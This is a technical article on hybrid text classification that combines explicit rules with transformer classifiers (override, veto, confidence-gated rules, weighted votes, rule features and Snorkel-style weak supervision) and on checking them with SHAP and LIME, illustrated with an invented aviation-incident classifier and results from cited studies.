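# Combining rules with transformer classifiers and checking them with SHAP and LIME

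## Rules, transformer classifiers and feature attributions

Text classification assigns documents to categories, such as an email to spam, a bank customer's question to the right department, or a pilot's account of a flight to "engine problem". Programmers mainly automate it by writing explicit rules or by training a model on labelled examples. The model is now usually a transformer, a type of neural network that has already learned from a large body of text before being adapted to the task. A hybrid system combines rules with a trained model, either in its output or in its training. Builders of such systems often want to know which words led to a decision, and many use SHAP and LIME, two methods that score how much each word or other input feature contributed to one prediction.

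Suppose a classifier marks aviation incident reports as urgent to help NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) sort them. ASRS receives confidential reports from pilots, controllers and cabin crew, generally more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Two analysts screen each report within five working days and can issue an alert when they find a hazard, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The invented classifier has one rule: if a report contains "smoke" and "cockpit", it is urgent, with a score of 1.

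### Rules, precision and coverage

A rule is an explicit condition with a stated consequence, in a form that a person can read. Fürnkranz (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, gives the standard shape:

IF f₁ AND f₂ AND … AND f_L THEN class = c

Each f is a test that an input passes or fails. A rule fires on an input, or covers it, when the input passes all of the rule's tests. In the example, f₁ is "the text contains *smoke*" and f₂ is "the text contains *cockpit*". Some rules test predicted labels instead of the text, such as "if the label *engine failure* applies, *emergency landing* should apply too".

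Two fractions describe how a rule performs on a collection of documents:

- coverage = inputs on which the rule fires ÷ all inputs
- precision = inputs on which the rule fires and its class is correct ÷ inputs on which it fires

An example in lecture slides from Simon's Rock, an American college, applies the rule "if single, then class *no*" to ten taxpayers. Four of the ten are single, so coverage is 40%. Two of those four belong to class *no*, so precision (called "accuracy" in the slides) is 50%.

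High precision on a few cases is weak evidence that a rule works. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a large language model write rules and tested them on held-out text. One rule, for finding quantities in court decisions, matched two passages in the development data and was right both times. On the test data, the quantity category scored 5.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision with recall, the share of true cases found. The rule also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. RuleChef therefore ranks rules by a cautious lower estimate of their precision, so that two correct matches out of two count for less than 95 out of 100.

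The word "precision" has another meaning in work on explanations. Anchors, a method described in *MAnchors* (2025), produces rules that summarise how a model behaves. The precision of such a rule is the share of the inputs it covers on which the model keeps its prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. For a rule inside a hybrid system, precision is measured against the correct label instead.

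Rules can also assign different classes to the same input. A common solution is a decision list, in which the program tries the rules in order and uses the class from the first one that matches. A default rule at the end classifies any input that no other rule matches. In many hybrids, the transformer replaces that default rule.

### From text to a thresholded score

A transformer classifier starts as a pre-trained language network, such as BERT or DeBERTa. Its builders then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled texts until it gives each text a useful score for each class. A tokenizer cuts each report into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and the network looks up a list of numbers for each token. Each layer then recomputes each token's numbers from those of the tokens around it, so "smoke" ends up with different numbers in "smoke filled the cockpit" and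 in "we saw no smoke".

The last layer produces one raw number per class, a logit z. Al Machot and Al Machot (2025), in *NASP-T*, a study of transformers on ASRS reports, convert each logit into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns a logit of 0 into 0.5, a logit of 2.2 into about 0.9, and −2.2 into about 0.1. Each class has its own sigmoid, so one report can fall into several categories at once. A threshold turns the score into a decision. At a threshold of 0.5, a report that scores 0.6 is classified as urgent and one that scores 0.2 is not. Lowering the threshold catches more urgent reports but also produces more false alarms. Al Machot and Al Machot tune a separate threshold for each class.

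The scores below are made up to illustrate what the transformer in the invented classifier might give. A real model's score would also depend on every other word in the report.

| Words in the report | Transformer alone | Does the rule fire? | Score from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.1 | no | none |
| only "cockpit" | 0.2 | no | none |
| only "smoke" | 0.6 | no | none |
| "smoke" and "cockpit" | 0.9 | yes | 1 |

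With a threshold of 0.5, the transformer already marks both "smoke" rows as urgent, so the rule raises a score here without changing a decision. Adding "smoke" raises the transformer's score by 0.5 if "cockpit" is absent and by 0.7 if it is present. How much "smoke" contributed to the 0.9 therefore depends on what we compare it with.

### Why builders combine them

The main argument for rules is control. A rule gives the same output every time, takes almost no compute to run, and can be changed individually by a person who dislikes it. Kovács and colleagues tried this on their faulty quantity rule by adding one sentence of feedback, which told the system never to match patterns like 1432/03. In a 92-second repair round, the category's F1 rose from 5.7 to 35.6. That is still a poor score, and two other rules repaired in the same round gained only 3.4 and 0.6 points. A category that nobody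 had touched lost 2.7 points, though these are single runs and repeated runs differ by about 3 points. Even so, a fine-tuned transformer can't be corrected this directly. Its builders would have to collect counterexamples, retrain it, and check what else had changed.

Rules don't recognize paraphrases. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a "flight deck" filling with "acrid white smoke" in *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-03* (2026). The US regulation on the same hazard, the eCFR's *§ 135.415 Service difficulty reports*, uses "crew compartment". The example rule would miss both wordings. It would also miss a Cessna flight listed in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Selected Smoke, Fire and Fumes Events in the United States, February–March 2012* (2012). Both pilots saw a whitish-blue haze and the flight diverted, but the narrative uses "smoke" only in the name of a checklist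 and never uses "cockpit". A builder can quickly add "flight deck" to the rule, but still has to think of other synonyms.

Literal matching can also make a rule fire on words that are negated. An entry about a Boeing 757 printed by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) contains the sentence "No fire or smoke indication was observed in the cockpit". The rule fires because "fire" and "smoke" both appear. "Urgent" would probably still be the correct label, because the crew had declared an emergency over a burning smell and warm spots on the floor. The match would then raise the rule's measured precision, even though the sentence denies the rule's condition.

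In another experiment with RuleChef, the system's 126 rules left 75 of 200 customer queries to a bank unanswered. They answered the other 125 (62.5%), 122 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 61.0%. A DeBERTa model that had seen no labelled examples for the task answered every query and reached 96.5% on both precision and recall. The rules were therefore about as reliable as the transformer on the queries they covered.

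Transformers can contradict what experts know about a domain. Al Machot and Al Machot counted how often a model assigned a label such as *engine failure* without the label that should accompany it, such as *emergency landing*. On 7,077 test reports, they found 323 such violations in the predictions of DistilBERT, a small transformer, and 1,159 in those of DeBERTa-v3. DeBERTa-v3 was also less accurate in this experiment, so part of its count may reflect a worse classifier. Some of the rules came from label statistics in the training data. The engine-failure rule has a weight of 0.85, a measure of how often it held in that data, so the correct labels for some flights may break the rule.

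The other failing is that a transformer gives a score without a reason. Its decision logic is encoded in millions of learned numbers, and Kovács and colleagues argue that in medicine, law or finance nobody can certify a prediction that does not trace back to an explicit pattern. A hybrid is meant to keep the network's accuracy while recovering some of that traceability. *HyDI* (Flügel and Mossakowski, 2026) describes a hybrid that sorts chemical compounds, rather than text, into 1,808 classes. A neural network handles most classes, and rules that a program learned from examples handle 314 of the most specific ones.

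Rules are not always easy to read, though. Flügel and Mossakowski had to translate their logical rules into plain English because chemists would not automatically understand them. Even when each rule is readable, there can be too many to read in full. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, in *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, extracted 9,939 rules from a model of fishing-vessel movements, and 8,956 remained after cleaning.

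### Explanations and their qualities

If a rule decided the output, the system can keep a rule trace, a record of which rules fired and which of them determined the result. The transformer has no such record, so an explanation has to come from another source. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation ante hoc if the predicting model supplies it, as a linear regression does through its weights, and post hoc if a separate method produces it without changing the predicting model.

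Post hoc attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to one prediction. LIME gets its scores by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among contributors. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes SHAP applied to text as showing how much each token affects the model's final decision. Both methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any type of model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

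*A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) uses LIME and SHAP in the typical way. Its explanation stage runs after the class is final and cannot change it. This stage collects keyword matches, LIME scores and SHAP scores, which a small language model then writes up as a paragraph for a human reviewer.

LIME and SHAP give local explanations, which concern a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, or all its behaviour for one class. Cesarini and colleagues add a middle level, the cohort, for a subgroup of the data. HyDI provides both local and global explanations. Its global explanation of the class *pyrazoles* is the rule itself, that the compound is a diazole and has two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond. Its local explanation for a molecule highlights the atoms that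 satisfied the rule. The printout marks the condition "is a diazole" as "not verified", because the neural network supplies this condition and no rule accounts for it.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart because an explanation can have either without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

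They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So neither experts' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. An aviation analyst would accept an explanation that put all the weight on "smoke", even if the model's output had in fact depended on the airline's name.

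Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find inputs on which the two differ. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. They apply the same standard to models described as inherently interpretable, and regard that description as a claim that still needs checking. The standard also applies to hybrid systems, because a readable rule explains a decision only if the system used that rule to make it.

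Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it with different random samples or a different baseline. The baseline is what replaces a removed feature: nothing, a mask token, or values from other examples. If "smoke" ranks first in one run and "cockpit" in the next, for the same report and model, an analyst cannot rely on either ranking. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues list instability among the known weaknesses of attribution methods. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a related requirement, that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations, and note that it is hard to test on text, where even the smallest change is discrete. Stability alone proves little, because a method that always gave the full score to the first word of a report would be perfectly stable but useless.

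## Combining rules and a transformer at prediction time

A hybrid classifier needs a procedure for texts where both the rules and the transformer produce an answer. In the invented aviation classifier, a report containing "smoke" and "cockpit" gets a score of 1 from the rule and 0.9 from the transformer, but an analyst's queue needs a single score. The rule can replace the transformer's output, block it, apply only when the transformer is unsure, count as one vote alongside the transformer's, or supply an input to a learned classifier. Such combinations are common in medicine. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a scoping review, found that deep learning for clinical notes had mostly complemented rules and seldom replaced them.

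### Override

In an override, a rule that fires decides the output, and the transformer handles everything else. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write this as:

output(x) = h_s(x) if x is in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise

Here h_s is a simple model that people can read, h_c is a complex one, and Ω is the set of inputs that go to the simple model. In the aviation example, Ω contains every report with both words. Those reports score 1 regardless of the transformer's score, and the others keep the transformer's scores of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6.

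With several rules, an override becomes a decision list with the transformer as its default. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes a version for two-class problems:

```
if x satisfies any positive rule:        return positive
else if x satisfies any negative rule:   return negative
else:                                    return black_box(x)
```

An input that satisfies both a positive and a negative rule is classified as positive because the positive rules are tried first. This order risks false positives to avoid false negatives, which is probably right for urgent reports. In a spam filter, losing a real email is worse than seeing an unwanted one, so the builder would try the "not spam" rules first.

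The main advantage of an override is that it is exact. A builder can promise that every report with both words will be marked urgent, and the rule trace gives the complete reason. The transformer doesn't need to run on inputs the rules cover.

Accuracy is a separate matter. Suppose the rules cover a share C of the inputs and are right on a share q of those, while the transformer would have been right on a share a of the same inputs. The override then changes the system's accuracy by:

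C × (q − a)

In the RuleChef experiment on bank queries, the rules covered 62.5% of the queries (C) and were right on 97.6% of those (q). DeBERTa was right on about 96.5% of all the queries. If it did equally well on the covered ones, letting the rules override it would have raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or one to two queries out of 200. But rules tend to cover the easy queries, so DeBERTa's accuracy on the covered ones (a) was probably higher than 96.5%, and the gain may have been zero.

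Ferry and colleagues call coverage "transparency" because it is the share of predictions that come from the readable model. Raising it can mean writing rules for harder inputs, where simple rules make more mistakes. Their theoretical analysis suggests that an intermediate level of coverage is best, and that a hybrid at that level could beat the complex model alone because the simple part is less prone to overfitting. They derive this from a loose upper bound on the error and warn practitioners not to rely on its exact values, so a builder has to find the best coverage by experiment.

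When a rule that overrides the transformer fires wrongly, the system discards the transformer's answer even if it was right. This often happens because the rule's pattern is too broad. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Chimera, Walmart's system for sorting millions of products into more than 5,000 types. One of its rules assigns the type "rings" to any product whose title contains "ring" or "rings". This works for diamond rings, but the pattern also matches a ring binder. In Chimera the rule only contributes to a vote, so other classifiers can outweigh it. Only the first stage, the Gate Keeper, can classify a product without running the classifiers.

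### Veto

A veto rule excludes a class without choosing another:

if a veto rule for class c fires, remove c; otherwise keep the transformer's output

When a rule vetoes the transformer's prediction, the system can use the next-best class or pass the text to a person. Walmart's product classification system, Chimera, had 5,401 veto rules in March 2014, which its analysts call blacklist rules, and 15,058 whitelist rules that assign a product type. Its learned classifiers predate transformers, and on their own they missed the 92% precision that Walmart required. After the team added rules, precision stayed between 92% and 93% over more than 16 million products. This result reflects both kinds of rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vetoes.

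Vetoes are useful for quick repairs. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues give the example of a new vendor who describes clothes in an unfamiliar vocabulary, so Chimera starts to misclassify them. Analysts who can't program can block predictions about clothes and send the products to a manual team while developers look for the cause. Writing a veto also takes less knowledge than writing an override, because the writer only needs to know what a product isn't.

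A veto typically fails by rejecting a true case. Suppose the aviation builder adds a veto that prevents any report denying smoke in the cockpit from being labeled urgent. The Boeing 757 report quoted earlier contains such a denial but was probably urgent, so the veto would wrongly remove it from the queue. An override that only assigns "urgent" can cause false alarms, but it can't cause a missed hazard.

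A network can also filter out false matches made by rules. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, matching rules search clinical notes for signs of disease complications, and a language model then checks whether the text negates them. The language model performed better than both the negation component of medspaCy, a library for clinical text, and no negation check. This combination makes sense because literal matching can find a term well but doesn't account well for the words around it.

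### Rules for uncertain predictions

An override ignores how sure the transformer is. A builder who trusts the transformer more than the rules can consult the rules only when its confidence is low. For two classes:

confidence = max(p, 1 − p)

output = the transformer's class if confidence > τ, and the rules' class otherwise

The builder chooses the threshold τ. At τ = 0.6, the system uses the rules when the transformer's score p is from 0.4 to 0.6, inclusive. In the aviation example, the report with both words scores 0.9, so the system uses the transformer's prediction and the rule has no effect. The report with only "smoke" has a confidence of exactly 0.6 and goes to the rules, but the system's one rule doesn't fire on it. This design helps only if the rules cover texts on which the transformer has low confidence, and it needs a default for those they don't cover.

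Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, tested the idea with τ = 0.6. They used tables of medical and biological measurements instead of text, and none of their classifiers was a transformer. The FOLD-R++ algorithm learned logic rules with exceptions from the training data. One of its rules diagnoses chronic kidney disease when serum creatinine exceeds 1.2. Wielinga and Heyninck combined the rules with four classifiers on five datasets and ran each of the 20 classifier-dataset pairs on ten random splits.

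Eight combinations showed a statistically significant change in accuracy (in %). SVM stands for support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

| Dataset | Classifier | Classifier alone | Hybrid | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli proteins | SVM | 57.06 | 87.50 | 95.15 |
| Autism screening | SVM | 72.62 | 94.04 | 93.40 |
| Heart disease | SVM | 63.52 | 71.30 | 74.26 |
| Ecoli proteins | neural network | 92.50 | 94.71 | 95.15 |
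| Chronic kidney disease | SVM | 91.38 | 93.13 | 62.00 |
| Breast cancer | neural network | 93.57 | 94.43 | 94.43 |
| Breast cancer | random forest | 96.36 | 95.50 | 94.43 |
| Autism screening | random forest | 97.38 | 96.10 | 93.40 |

The large gains came from adding rules to an SVM that barely worked on its own. On autism screening, the SVM had an accuracy of 72.62% and an F1 of 84.13%. If 72.6% of people had the same label, a program that gave everyone that label would get almost exactly those figures. On the Ecoli data, the SVM's F1 was only 23.37%, and using the rules alone would have been better. The other gains were small. The random forest was already strong, and it lost about a point on two datasets because rules replaced some of its correct but low-confidence predictions.

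The kidney data are the strongest evidence for this design. The rules alone were right on only 62% of patients, yet they improved the SVM by almost two points because the system used them only where the SVM's confidence was low. Letting the same rules override the SVM would have made the system much less accurate.

The fourth classifier, k-nearest neighbours, did not change on any dataset, possibly because of how it calculates confidence. It takes a vote among similar records, five by default in the software library that Wielinga and Heyninck used. With five votes, the winning class has at least three, so confidence never falls below 0.6.

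The design depends on calibration. A score is calibrated if, among all the texts that score 0.9, about 90% really belong to the class. If a classifier is often wrong at high confidence, those errors never reach the rules. Wielinga and Heyninck describe an SVM that labelled a person "autistic" with a confidence of 0.01. The likelier of two classes must have a probability of at least 0.5, so the score evidently did not match the label. The rules corrected the wrong label, but a correct label with the same faulty score would also have gone to the rules.

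### The asthma study

Xie, Zeiger and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Asthma-Related Symptoms From Electronic Health Records*, reversed the roles, using rules to make the decision and a BERT model to correct it when the model's score was extreme enough. They looked for cough, dyspnea (shortness of breath), wheezing and chest tightness in the notes of adults with mild asthma at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health care system. Annotators labelled 9,600 notes, 8,000 for development and 1,600 for validation. The researchers refined the rules over ten batches of notes, adding lists of phrases for negation, uncertainty, past symptoms and relatives' symptoms. They also trained a separate BERT classifier for each symptom.

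The combination works on one sentence and one symptom at a time, where p is BERT's score:

- If the rules give "yes", change it to "no" when p is below a threshold t_yes.
- If the rules give "no", change it to "yes" when p is above a threshold t_no.

A note counts as "yes" if at least one of its sentences does. The results on the 1,600 validation notes, given as precision / recall in %, were:

| Level and symptom | Rules | BERT | Hybrid |
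|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence: cough | 96.95 / 93.74 | 95.90 / 94.70 | 97.17 / 95.95 |
| Sentence: dyspnea | 96.55 / 93.75 | 91.65 / 90.40 | 96.86 / 93.90 |
| Sentence: wheezing | 96.52 / 94.69 | 93.06 / 94.12 | 96.53 / 94.88 |
| Sentence: chest tightness | 97.41 / 93.89 | 93.73 / 95.56 | 97.42 / 94.72 |
| Note: cough | 96.90 / 97.20 | 96.32 / 97.67 | 97.70 / 99.07 |
| Note: dyspnea | 97.15 / 97.15 | 91.64 / 93.73 | 97.71 / 97.15 |
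| Note: wheezing | 96.44 / 96.44 | 92.50 / 95.79 | 96.76 / 96.76 |
| Note: chest tightness | 97.77 / 95.64 | 93.66 / 96.73 | 97.42 / 96.00 |

The rules were more precise than BERT for every symptom at both levels. The hybrid improved on the rules mainly by finding more coughs. For wheezing it performed almost identically to the rules, and for chest tightness BERT alone had the higher recall.

Even these modest gains are probably overstated, because Xie and colleagues chose both thresholds by maximising F1 on the same 1,600 notes they used for scoring. They searched t_yes upwards from 0 and t_no downwards from 1. At those starting values BERT changes nothing and the hybrid is identical to the rules, so the search could only match or beat the rules on those notes. The sentence-level F1 gains over the rules were 0.013 for cough and between 0.001 and 0.005 for the other symptoms. The smaller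 gains might well disappear on new notes.

The comparison may also favour the rules over BERT. Every annotated note contained at least one phrase from the team's symptom list, so the recall figures don't cover notes that describe a symptom only in words missing from the list. The team also had more than 11 million notes available but pre-trained BERT on only the annotated ones because memory was limited.

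BERT made some confident errors. It gave dyspnea a score of 0.825 in a sentence about a patient "not complaining of shortness of breath", and chest tightness only 0.033 in "no wheezing or dyspnea but chest feels tight". If the rules had both sentences right, keeping their answers would have required a t_no above 0.825 and a t_yes below 0.033. Thresholds that strict would also block many of BERT's useful corrections.

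Fu, Thorsteinsdottir and colleagues (2022) found a similarly small improvement in an earlier study of falls among older patients, *A hybrid model to identify fall occurrence from electronic health records*. They used BERT because "fall" has several meanings and a note may mention only the risk of a fall, then corrected its output with handwritten rules. Adding the rules raised F1 from 0.963 to 0.971, according to *The use of natural language processing in detecting and predicting falls*, a review of 26 studies by Trinh, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

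The hybrid's F1 of 0.971 is for single sentences, with a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 95.4%. Its F1 was 0.985 for whole documents and 0.954 for patients. According to Trinh and colleagues, the study compared its models without a statistical test, so a difference of 0.008 could be partly chance. Fu and colleagues valued the rules as a way to make custom fixes to BERT's results, so the hybrid is still a more natural use of rules than that difference suggests.

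### Weighted vote

A vote combines the rule's score r and the transformer's score p with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = w × r + (1 − w) × p

With equal weights, the aviation report containing both words gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the decisions are the same as under an override. When the rule fires, it contributes 0.5 by itself, so the report is classified as urgent even if the transformer gives it 0. The transformer can outvote the rule only if w is below 0.5. At w = 0.3, for example, it does so when p is below about 0.29.

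The builder must also decide how to score a rule that doesn't match a report. If the system leaves the rule out, the report with only "smoke" keeps the transformer's 0.6 and remains urgent. If the system gives the rule a score of 0, the same report drops to 0.3 and leaves the urgent queue, although the system has no rule marking it as harmless. When the rules match few reports, scoring non-matches as 0 would damage most of the transformer's predictions.

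Priyadarshinee, Chandra S. and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Explainable Phishing URL Detection Using Transformer-Based Embeddings*, propose a combined score for web addresses that may belong to fraudulent sites. A learned classifier estimates the probability of phishing, P. Separately, a set of rules looks for warning signs such as link shorteners, odd domain endings and too many subdomains. The system then computes:

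RuleScore = rules that fired ÷ all rules

Trust Index = w_ml × (1 − P) + w_rule × (1 − RuleScore)

The two weights sum to 1, and a high index means a safe address. Fixed thresholds divide the index into "Safe", "Suspicious" and "Phishing". The middle category is an advantage of a graded score, because an analyst can look at the doubtful addresses first.

However, the formula counts each rule that doesn't fire as evidence of safety. With equal weights, an address with P = 0.9 that triggers one rule out of ten has a Trust Index of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Adding ten rules about other tricks, none of which fires, raises the index to 0.525 and makes the same address look safer. The formula also counts every rule equally, however precise it is. A builder could avoid both problems by ignoring rules that don't fire and scoring each rule that does by its measured precision. Priyadarshinee and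 colleagues acknowledge that the weights are hard to tune and that the system still needs testing on data from several sources.

### Rule features

The last design passes the rules' results to a learned classifier, which works out from labelled examples how much each one matters. The transformer turns the text into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding. The rules produce a second list, f, of flags and counts, and the program joins the two end to end:

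input to the classifier = [e ‖ f]

The phishing detector does this too, before it computes the Trust Index. MiniLM, a small transformer, produces e from the address. f contains features such as the address's length, its number of dots, and whether it contains an "@" or a typical phishing keyword. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then estimates P from e and f. Since the separate rules also look for phishing keywords, the same keyword can count twice in the Trust Index.

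Imprecise rules work well as features. A long address, for example, is too weak a sign of phishing to override the model's prediction, but a classifier can learn to give it a little weight or to use it only in combination with other signs. The builder doesn't have to set any weights by hand.

The tradeoff is that the rule no longer guarantees an outcome. Suppose the aviation classifier adds v × f to the transformer's logit, where v is a learned weight and f is 1 if the rule fires and 0 otherwise. The report with both words has a logit of 2.2 and a score of 0.9. If training sets v to 1.5, the logit rises to 3.7 and the score to about 0.98. If training leaves v at 0, the score stays at 0.9 and the rule has no effect, even though it still fires and appears in the system's documentation.

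A network can easily end up ignoring a rule feature. The embedding already reflects the words "smoke" and "cockpit", so a flag for them may add nothing that lowers the training error. If the rule fires on only one text in a thousand, the network also has few examples from which to learn the flag's weight. A random forest may rarely consider the flag because the embedding supplies so many other features. With 384 embedding numbers and one flag, a forest that considers 19 random features at each split, a common setting for that many inputs, would consider the flag at only about one split in 20. The builder can check whether a model uses the flag by reversing it on a set of texts and counting how many outputs change.

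### Choosing a design

One system can combine several designs. Chimera uses some rules to classify inputs before its classifiers run, then takes a vote among the classifiers and applies vetoes to the result. The best design for a given rule depends mostly on how the rule's precision compares with the transformer's accuracy on the same texts, and on whether someone will need an exact reason for the decision.

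| Design | Rule precision | Coverage | Cost of error | Exact reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Must exceed the transformer's accuracy on the covered texts | Any; both gains and damage grow with it | Suits costly misses if the rules assign the class that must not be missed | Yes, whenever a rule fires |
| Veto | Must be high, because each wrong veto can lose a true case | Can be low | Suits costly false alarms | For excluding a class, but not for the class that remains |
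| Rules when the transformer is unsure | Can be mediocre overall, but must beat the transformer on uncertain texts | Must include the uncertain texts | Risky if confident errors are the costly ones | Only when the rules decide |
| Weighted vote | Can be moderate if the weights reflect it | Can be low if silent rules abstain | Suits cases where a person can review middling scores | No, because part of the score comes from the transformer |
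| Rule features | Can be low | Must be high enough for training to learn a weight | Suits cases where average accuracy matters more than any single error | No |

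## Using rules to train the transformer

The designs so far apply the rules to each new text, but rules can instead be used to train the transformer. In weak supervision, rules label a large set of texts, and the transformer learns from those labels instead of human ones. Another approach raises the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, when a prediction breaks a rule. Either way, the trained classifier can run without the rules. It can then handle wordings that no rule mentions, but its outputs are not guaranteed to follow the rules used in training.

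### Votes and abstentions

In weak supervision, each rule votes for a class or abstains. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used system in which experts write the rules as short programs, called labelling functions. A "label model" then merges the votes on each text into one probability, and a classifier trains on the texts and their probabilities. This saves time because one rule can label thousands of texts. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than by labelling by hand, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those built from seven hours of hand labels.

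Suppose the builder of the aviation classifier writes three rules that can vote either way. The accuracies are invented.

| Rule | Votes "urgent" on | Votes "not urgent" on | Accuracy when it votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | "declared an emergency" | "no emergency" | 90% |
| Diversion | "diverted" | "continued to destination" | 60% |
| Injury | "injured" | "no injuries" | 60% |

In one report, the crew declared an emergency but continued to their destination with no injuries. A majority vote gives "not urgent" by two to one. A label model gives more weight to the more accurate rule. If a rule has accuracy a, its vote multiplies the odds of its class by a / (1 − a), which is 9 for the emergency rule and 1.5 for each of the others. If the two classes are equally common and the rules make their errors independently:

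odds of "urgent" = 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

probability of "urgent" = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8

A rule that abstains drops out of the calculation. Without the injury rule's vote, the odds would be 9 / 1.5 = 6 and the probability about 0.86.

The builder doesn't normally know the accuracies, since the texts have no correct labels to compare with. Snorkel estimates them from how often the rules agree. Two independent rules with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

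agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

In the example, the emergency rule agrees with each of the other two rules 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The second line of the formula turns these rates into 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the emergency rule, (2a − 1)² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives a = 0.9. An accuracy of 0.1 would fit equally well, so the method relies on the rules being mostly better than chance. Snorkel fits a larger statistical model to all the votes at once but uses the same information.

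The estimate can be badly wrong if rules share their errors. In an example from Ratner and colleagues, five of ten rules always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical rules are 100% accurate and the other five 50%. Snorkel therefore also looks for pairs of rules that agree unusually often and accounts for the correlation.

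This risk still applies. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes a system that uses Snorkel to combine votes on hospital discharge summaries. Fifteen rules look up diagnosis codes and eight match text patterns. Another 96 votes come from a language model, which answers each of 32 items three times, once for each version of the extraction. These three answers probably share many mistakes, and on most items they outnumber the votes from the other rules.

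Weighting the votes often makes little difference. On five of Snorkel's applications, it improved the accuracy of the labels by between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points over a majority vote. Weighting helps most when texts get a moderate number of votes. If most texts get only one vote, there are few conflicts to resolve, and if they get very many, the majority is usually right.

### Learning from uncertain labels

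The transformer then trains on the probabilities. For the report labelled 0.8, the loss is 0.8 times the loss for "urgent" plus 0.2 times the loss for "not urgent". With the usual logarithmic loss, a transformer score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.54, and a score of 0.8 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.50. Training thus discourages scores more extreme than the probabilities derived from the votes.

The transformer can learn signals that the rules leave out because it trains on whole texts. Reports that mention a declared emergency may also mention oxygen masks or a burning smell, and the transformer can learn to associate those words with urgency. Ratner and colleagues found an example in medical abstracts. All 33 of their rules abstained on a sentence about a patient who developed muscle weakness after receiving magnesium, but a neural network trained on the rules' labels correctly identified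 magnesium as the cause.

Snorkel's label model gives a rule the same accuracy on every text, and texts that get no votes add nothing to training. *Self-Training with Weak Supervision* (Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems with a system called ASTRA. A "student" classifier, which uses a pre-trained language network, first learns from a small hand-labelled set. It then labels all the other texts, including those on which every rule abstains. A second network, the "teacher", combines the student's label with the rules' votes, using weights between 0 and 1 that depend on the text. The student then trains on the combined labels, and the cycle repeats.

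One question in their data asks what President Lyndon Johnson's reform program was called. The correct answer type is "entity". Of the four rules that fire, two vote "human", one "entity" and one "description", so a majority vote is wrong. The teacher gives a weight of 1 to the "entity" rule, to one "human" rule and to the student, which also predicts "entity". It gives the other two rules a weight of 0. ASTRA spreads the weight it withheld, 2 out of a possible 5, evenly over the six answer types. If the student is certain, the combined label is:

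entity = (1 + 1 + 2/6) / 5 ≈ 0.47

human = (1 + 2/6) / 5 ≈ 0.27

The results below are accuracies or F1 scores, in %. "Self-training" means that the student learns from its own labels without any rules.

| Dataset | Rule coverage | Majority vote of rules | Hand labels only | Self-training | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 95 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 71.1 | 80.3 |
| Text-message spam | 40 | 48.4 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
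| YouTube spam | 87 | 82.2 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Census income | 100 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 83.1 |
| Restaurant queries | 14 | 40.9 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| Married couples | 25 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 51.4 | 62.3 |

The difference between the last two columns best shows what the rules added. The gain averages 5.4 points, but ranges from 0.2 for text-message spam to 10.9 for finding married couples in sentences. After training, the student alone scored only 0.4 points below the teacher, which still uses the rules, so a builder could discard the rules at that point and lose very little accuracy.

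### Language models that write the rules

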